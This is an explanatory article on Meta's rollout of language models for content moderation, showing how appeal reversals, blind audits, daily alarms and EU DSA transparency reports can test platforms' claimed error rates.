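Meta says its newer models have made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations in tests since March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The article also quotes an insider who said the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

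The employees who complained of wrongful removals to the *Guardian* in November were harsher. One called the change "really a mess", Harrison Dupré reports.

Meta's figures and the employees' accounts could both be accurate. Meta's claim is about an average, so large gains on one kind of violation can offset losses on another. In this invented example, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 57% more on misinformation.

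| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 1,000 | 800 |
| Misinformation | 100 | 157 |
| Total | 1,100 | 957 |

Meta's early results varied a good deal by subject. In March, Meta reported over 60% fewer mistakes on adult sexual solicitation. If the overall 13% is comparable, the gains on some other subjects must have been much smaller, and mistakes on some may have increased. Meta gave no result for misinformation.

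The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. If a model's error rate drops by 13% but it makes twice as many decisions, it makes 74% more mistakes. With fewer staff to correct them, the mistakes may also last longer, which is part of what the employees described.

Meta and its employees both have reasons to see the change as they do. The Decoder reports that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the motive. Employees are seeing colleagues lose their jobs, and they hear more about cases that go wrong than cases that go right. Their accounts are good evidence that particular failures occur, but they can't establish an error rate.

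Meta's figures suggest that precision did not collapse overall, at least up to June 2026. By then, language models were handling about half of review requests, and precision had stayed roughly level on Facebook and risen on Instagram. But the figures are too broad to rule out serious problems with misinformation or in smaller languages, and they predate the employees' November accounts.

A fair test would have the model and ordinary reviewers judge the same random sample of real posts, including ones the platform had left up. Separate experts who didn't know either verdict would then decide each case. Meta says it compares its models with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but it has not published the samples or results needed to check the 13% figure. Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms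 had disclosed little about how they test such systems.

To settle the dispute, Meta would need to publish:

- wrongful removals and missed violations as separate figures, with the number of posts behind each;
- results for each rule and language, with confidence intervals;
- error rates after launch as well as in tests;
- how often people appealed against decisions by the model and by staff, and how often they won.

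The test would have to be fairly large. If people get 10% of posts wrong, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes gets 8.7% wrong. With separate samples for people and the model, a test would need almost 8,000 posts in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. Meta could easily do this for English, but doing it for misinformation in every language would be much harder.

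### What successful appeals can prove

An outsider who distrusts a platform's audit can look at its appeals instead. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows how a platform's own reversals on appeal can prove that it missed a precision target. All three authors work at Meta, but the paper is theoretical and reports no company data.

When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, it concedes that the removal was wrong. The number of reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Most wronged authors never appeal, so the true number is higher. This minimum holds regardless of who appeals, but the success rate of appeals does not indicate the overall error rate.

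The method requires a platform to state in advance the largest share of its removals that it will accept being wrong, called an error budget. In the paper's example, a platform with an error budget of 3% makes one million removals, so its limit is 30,000 wrongful ones. It reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, which means at least 4.7% were wrong and the platform exceeded its budget.

The platform might reply that some reversals were favours to users or mistakes by the appeal reviewers. If ε is the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, the platform has still missed its target as long as

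(1 − ε) × 47,000 > 30,000.

The two sides are equal when ε is 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%. To reject the conclusion, the platform would have to argue that more than 36.2% of its successful appeals should not count.

The check can also give an early warning, because the platform exceeds its budget as soon as it has reversed more than 30,000 removals, about 64% of the eventual 47,000. If the eventual total were 150,000, the platform would reach that point after only 20% of the reversals.

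The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every reversal counted belongs to one of the million removals. If the platform counts all reversals in March against all removals in March, some of the reversals will concern posts it removed in February.
- The platform counts each removal only once, however many times the author complains.
- The appeal reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same rule, just as strictly, as the first decision.
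- The platform set the error budget beforehand, for this group of removals, without basing it on appeal results.

Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely reason for an apparent breach. A table of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts that staff restored in bulk after a software fault. Dropped penalties can cause similar confusion. In the first half of 2025, for example, Meta said that an education programme had led to the removal of over two million strikes. Removing these strikes was not an admission that the original decisions were wrong.

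The requirement for the same evidence matters especially for misinformation because it excludes many of the accurate posts that a filter wrongly blocks. If the election volunteer wins an appeal because the reviewer reads the whole post, the reversal counts, since the post already contained the words "That's wrong". But if the resident at the levee wins by attaching a second video, the reversal doesn't count because the reviewer had new evidence.

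### Why few reversals prove nothing

A platform may have very few reversals because its filter is excellent, or because authors don't know their posts were blocked, can't find the appeal form, or face reviewers who reject every appeal. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a company could pass a check based on reversals by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals.

Counting successful appeals sometimes can't reveal that a platform has exceeded its limit on wrongful removals. If users can appeal only 20,000 of a million removals, reversals can't exceed 2%, even if wrongful removals exceed a 3% limit. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative" instead of as evidence of compliance. Blocking posts without notifying users has much the same effect as restricting appeals.

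In spring 2020, YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about 1.4% of the number it removed that quarter. Half of the appeals succeeded, but even if every reinstatement corrected an error made that quarter, these errors would not have exceeded a 3% budget for wrongful removals.

Comparing reversals with the platform's audit can reveal a faulty audit or mismatched records, but it can't reveal a bad filter, because both figures rise when the filter makes more mistakes. Suppose the audit finds that at most 5% of the million removals, or 50,000, were wrong. The platform's 47,000 reversals are consistent with that. If the filter then gets much worse, a good audit might find that up to 16% of removals, or 160,000, were wrong, and 150,000 reversals would still be consistent with it. To detect a bad filter, the platform needs a target that does not rise with the error rate.

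User reports can set a similar limit on recall, the share of violations the system catches. Suppose the platform's million removals include every violation it caught, and it later confirms 140,000 violations it had missed. Even if every removal was correct, its recall was at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Publishing this limit alongside the reversals would make it harder for a platform to improve one figure by letting the other get worse. The method works less well for misinformation, where a post may look acceptable until new evidence shows it was false.

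### Two kinds of error that audits miss

Auditors usually learn the rules from the same documents and training as the people who built the filter, so if the company misreads its own rule, the auditors probably will too. Meta's rules, for example, treat claims about the polio and COVID-19 vaccines differently. Suppose staff and auditors all thought the rules forbade denying that either vaccine works, and the filter was built to match. The audit would count every wrongly deleted COVID-19 post as a correct removal, appeal reviewers would reject users' complaints, and the audit and appeal results would both look excellent.

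More checking of the same kind may not help much. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

The other error arises because blocking a post also prevents the replies and fact-checks that might have shown whether it was true. A bank has the same problem with loan applicants it turns down, since it never learns whether they would have repaid.

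The levee video is easy to audit because the county confirmed the breach at 9. Suppose instead that a nurse posts that a hospital has run out of a common medicine, and a filter blocks the post because no source confirms it. Nobody asks the hospital. A month later, an auditor searches the web and finds nothing, because the filter suppressed the evidence. The auditor marks the removal as correct, which raises the filter's measured precision.

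### Designing a better audit

Blind labelling is the simplest improvement. Auditors see removed posts mixed with posts the platform left up, without the filter's score or the earlier verdict, so neither can sway them. A second person labels some of the posts independently. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar check on successful appeals, in which reviewers who don't know the outcome judge a sample again by the original standard. At least some of the auditors should come from outside the company, to catch misreadings of the rules that its staff share.

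Misinformation audits also need to revisit claims later. An auditor could check a removal the next day, after a month and after six months, each time recording whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available when the platform made it and whether the claim now appears to be true. A temporary hold on the levee video at 6 a.m. might have been reasonable, even though the video was accurate. The auditor needs to record both answers so that the audit counts the neighbours' loss without faulting the software for missing something nobody at the platform could have known.

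Rechecking won't help with the nurse's post if nobody investigates the shortage. A platform could then release a small random sample of the posts its filter would have blocked and follow what happens to them. The filter in the earlier example blocks 18,900 of a million posts a day. If half of those are low-risk and the platform releases one in a hundred of them, about 95 posts a day go public, or about 2,800 in 30 days. That is enough to estimate precision to within about two percentage points, if the platform can establish which posts were true.

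Some of the released posts will be false, about 45 a day if they are like the filter's other blocks. The platform should therefore not release posts with claims that could cause serious harm before anyone corrects them, such as fake cures and wrong voting hours. But it then gets no direct evidence of its errors on those subjects, where they matter most. Many released posts will also have too few readers for anyone to confirm or correct them, so staff would still have to investigate.

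Before switching on a new filter, a platform can test it more safely by having it score posts for a month without acting on them. Posts the filter would have blocked stay up unless the existing system removes them, and staff can see which ones turn out to be accurate.

Results for each language and topic need larger samples. If precision is about 90%, auditors need roughly 380 posts to measure it to within three percentage points. Covering all 24 official EU languages would take about 9,200 posts. At five minutes a post, labelling them once would take some 770 hours, which is very little for a large platform. Splitting each language into ten topics would take ten times as long. If a small language has fewer than 380 misinformation removals, auditors can check them all.

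### Catching a sudden failure

A platform needs to check a sample of removals every day to catch a bug that lasts two days, because a six-monthly report would come too late.

If one removal in ten is normally wrong and staff check 200 removals a day, they should find about 20 mistakes. An alarm set at 33 mistakes a day would go off by chance about once a year. If a bug doubled the error rate, the alarm would have about a 90% chance of going off on the first day. With only 20 checks a day, an alarm set at seven mistakes would go off by chance about as rarely, but it would have only about a 9% chance of catching the same bug on the first day.

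A platform that runs separate alarms for many languages and topics will get more false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each independent check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40% with 20 checks and 92% with 100. So a sensible first response to an alarm is to label more posts from the same group within the hour.

Some signals, such as a jump in removals under one rule or in appeals from one country, arrive sooner than labels but are harder to interpret. On polling day, removals for false voting information may rise because people are posting more of it. If a large share of those removals match a single database entry, staff should check that entry first.

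Meta says it monitors every model after launch and can quickly adjust one that goes wrong, but it gives no figures for how quickly. To undo a failure, a platform needs records of which model version, threshold and database entry led to each removal. It can then:

1. switch back to the previous version or disable the faulty entry;
2. find every post that the fault affected, whether or not the author appealed;
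3. restore the posts, starting with the most urgent, and cancel any strikes;
4. tell the authors what happened.

The time from the first wrongful removal to the rollback is worth reporting because a late rollback can restore a post after it has stopped being useful. Suppose staff find at noon on election day that a filter entry about voting hours is blocking corrections, including one posted by a volunteer. The volunteer should not have to appeal, but if staff wait until evening to roll back the entry, the post will reappear after the polls have closed.

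### What EU reports require and leave undefined

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* also requires them to report every six months on a common template, within two months of the end of each period. The first period was July to December 2025. According to Agarwal and colleagues, platforms use the template to report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, and to explain how they calculated each figure. This is an improvement, since *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* found that many earlier reports did not clearly explain how platforms had compiled their statistics.

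The rules don't say how platforms should work out whether a decision was accurate. Agarwal and colleagues think the text would allow a platform to relabel a random sample, to count a decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed it, or to give only a description in words. A platform that measures accuracy by appeals can raise its reported figure by rejecting more of them.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight large platforms' first reports using the common template. The table shows the overall figures that five of these platforms reported for their moderation systems, rounded to one decimal place.

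| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.2% |

Facebook's software missed almost half of the violations, yet its accuracy rounds to 100%, presumably because nearly all posts are acceptable and it left them alone. Facebook's precision is higher here than in Meta's worldwide audit, which also includes human decisions and countries outside the EU.

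Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy for its software, but these figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 90%, even if the software correctly left no acceptable posts alone. Snapchat may have calculated the figures from different samples, which would make each of them hard to interpret.

Taken literally, YouTube's recall figures mean that its software missed more than 99% of violations in users' posts but caught nearly 100% of those in advertisements. It seems more likely that YouTube counted different things in the two cases than that its software performed so differently.

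The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Figures by country can hide errors in a minority language, because speakers of the majority language write most of the posts.

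Outsiders also can't easily check platforms' reported totals against the EU's database of statements of reasons. For the same six months, YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative under its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. Anyone comparing reversals with removals would first have to work out which removals to count.

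The DSA also doesn't require a platform to set a target in advance, so there is no error budget for its reversals to exceed. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish an error budget for each defined group of removals, along with the number of those removals they later reversed. They acknowledge that a company could protect itself by choosing a very lax target, so they would require it to publish the target it uses internally and to explain any change publicly. A regulator would still need access to internal records to check that the two targets match.
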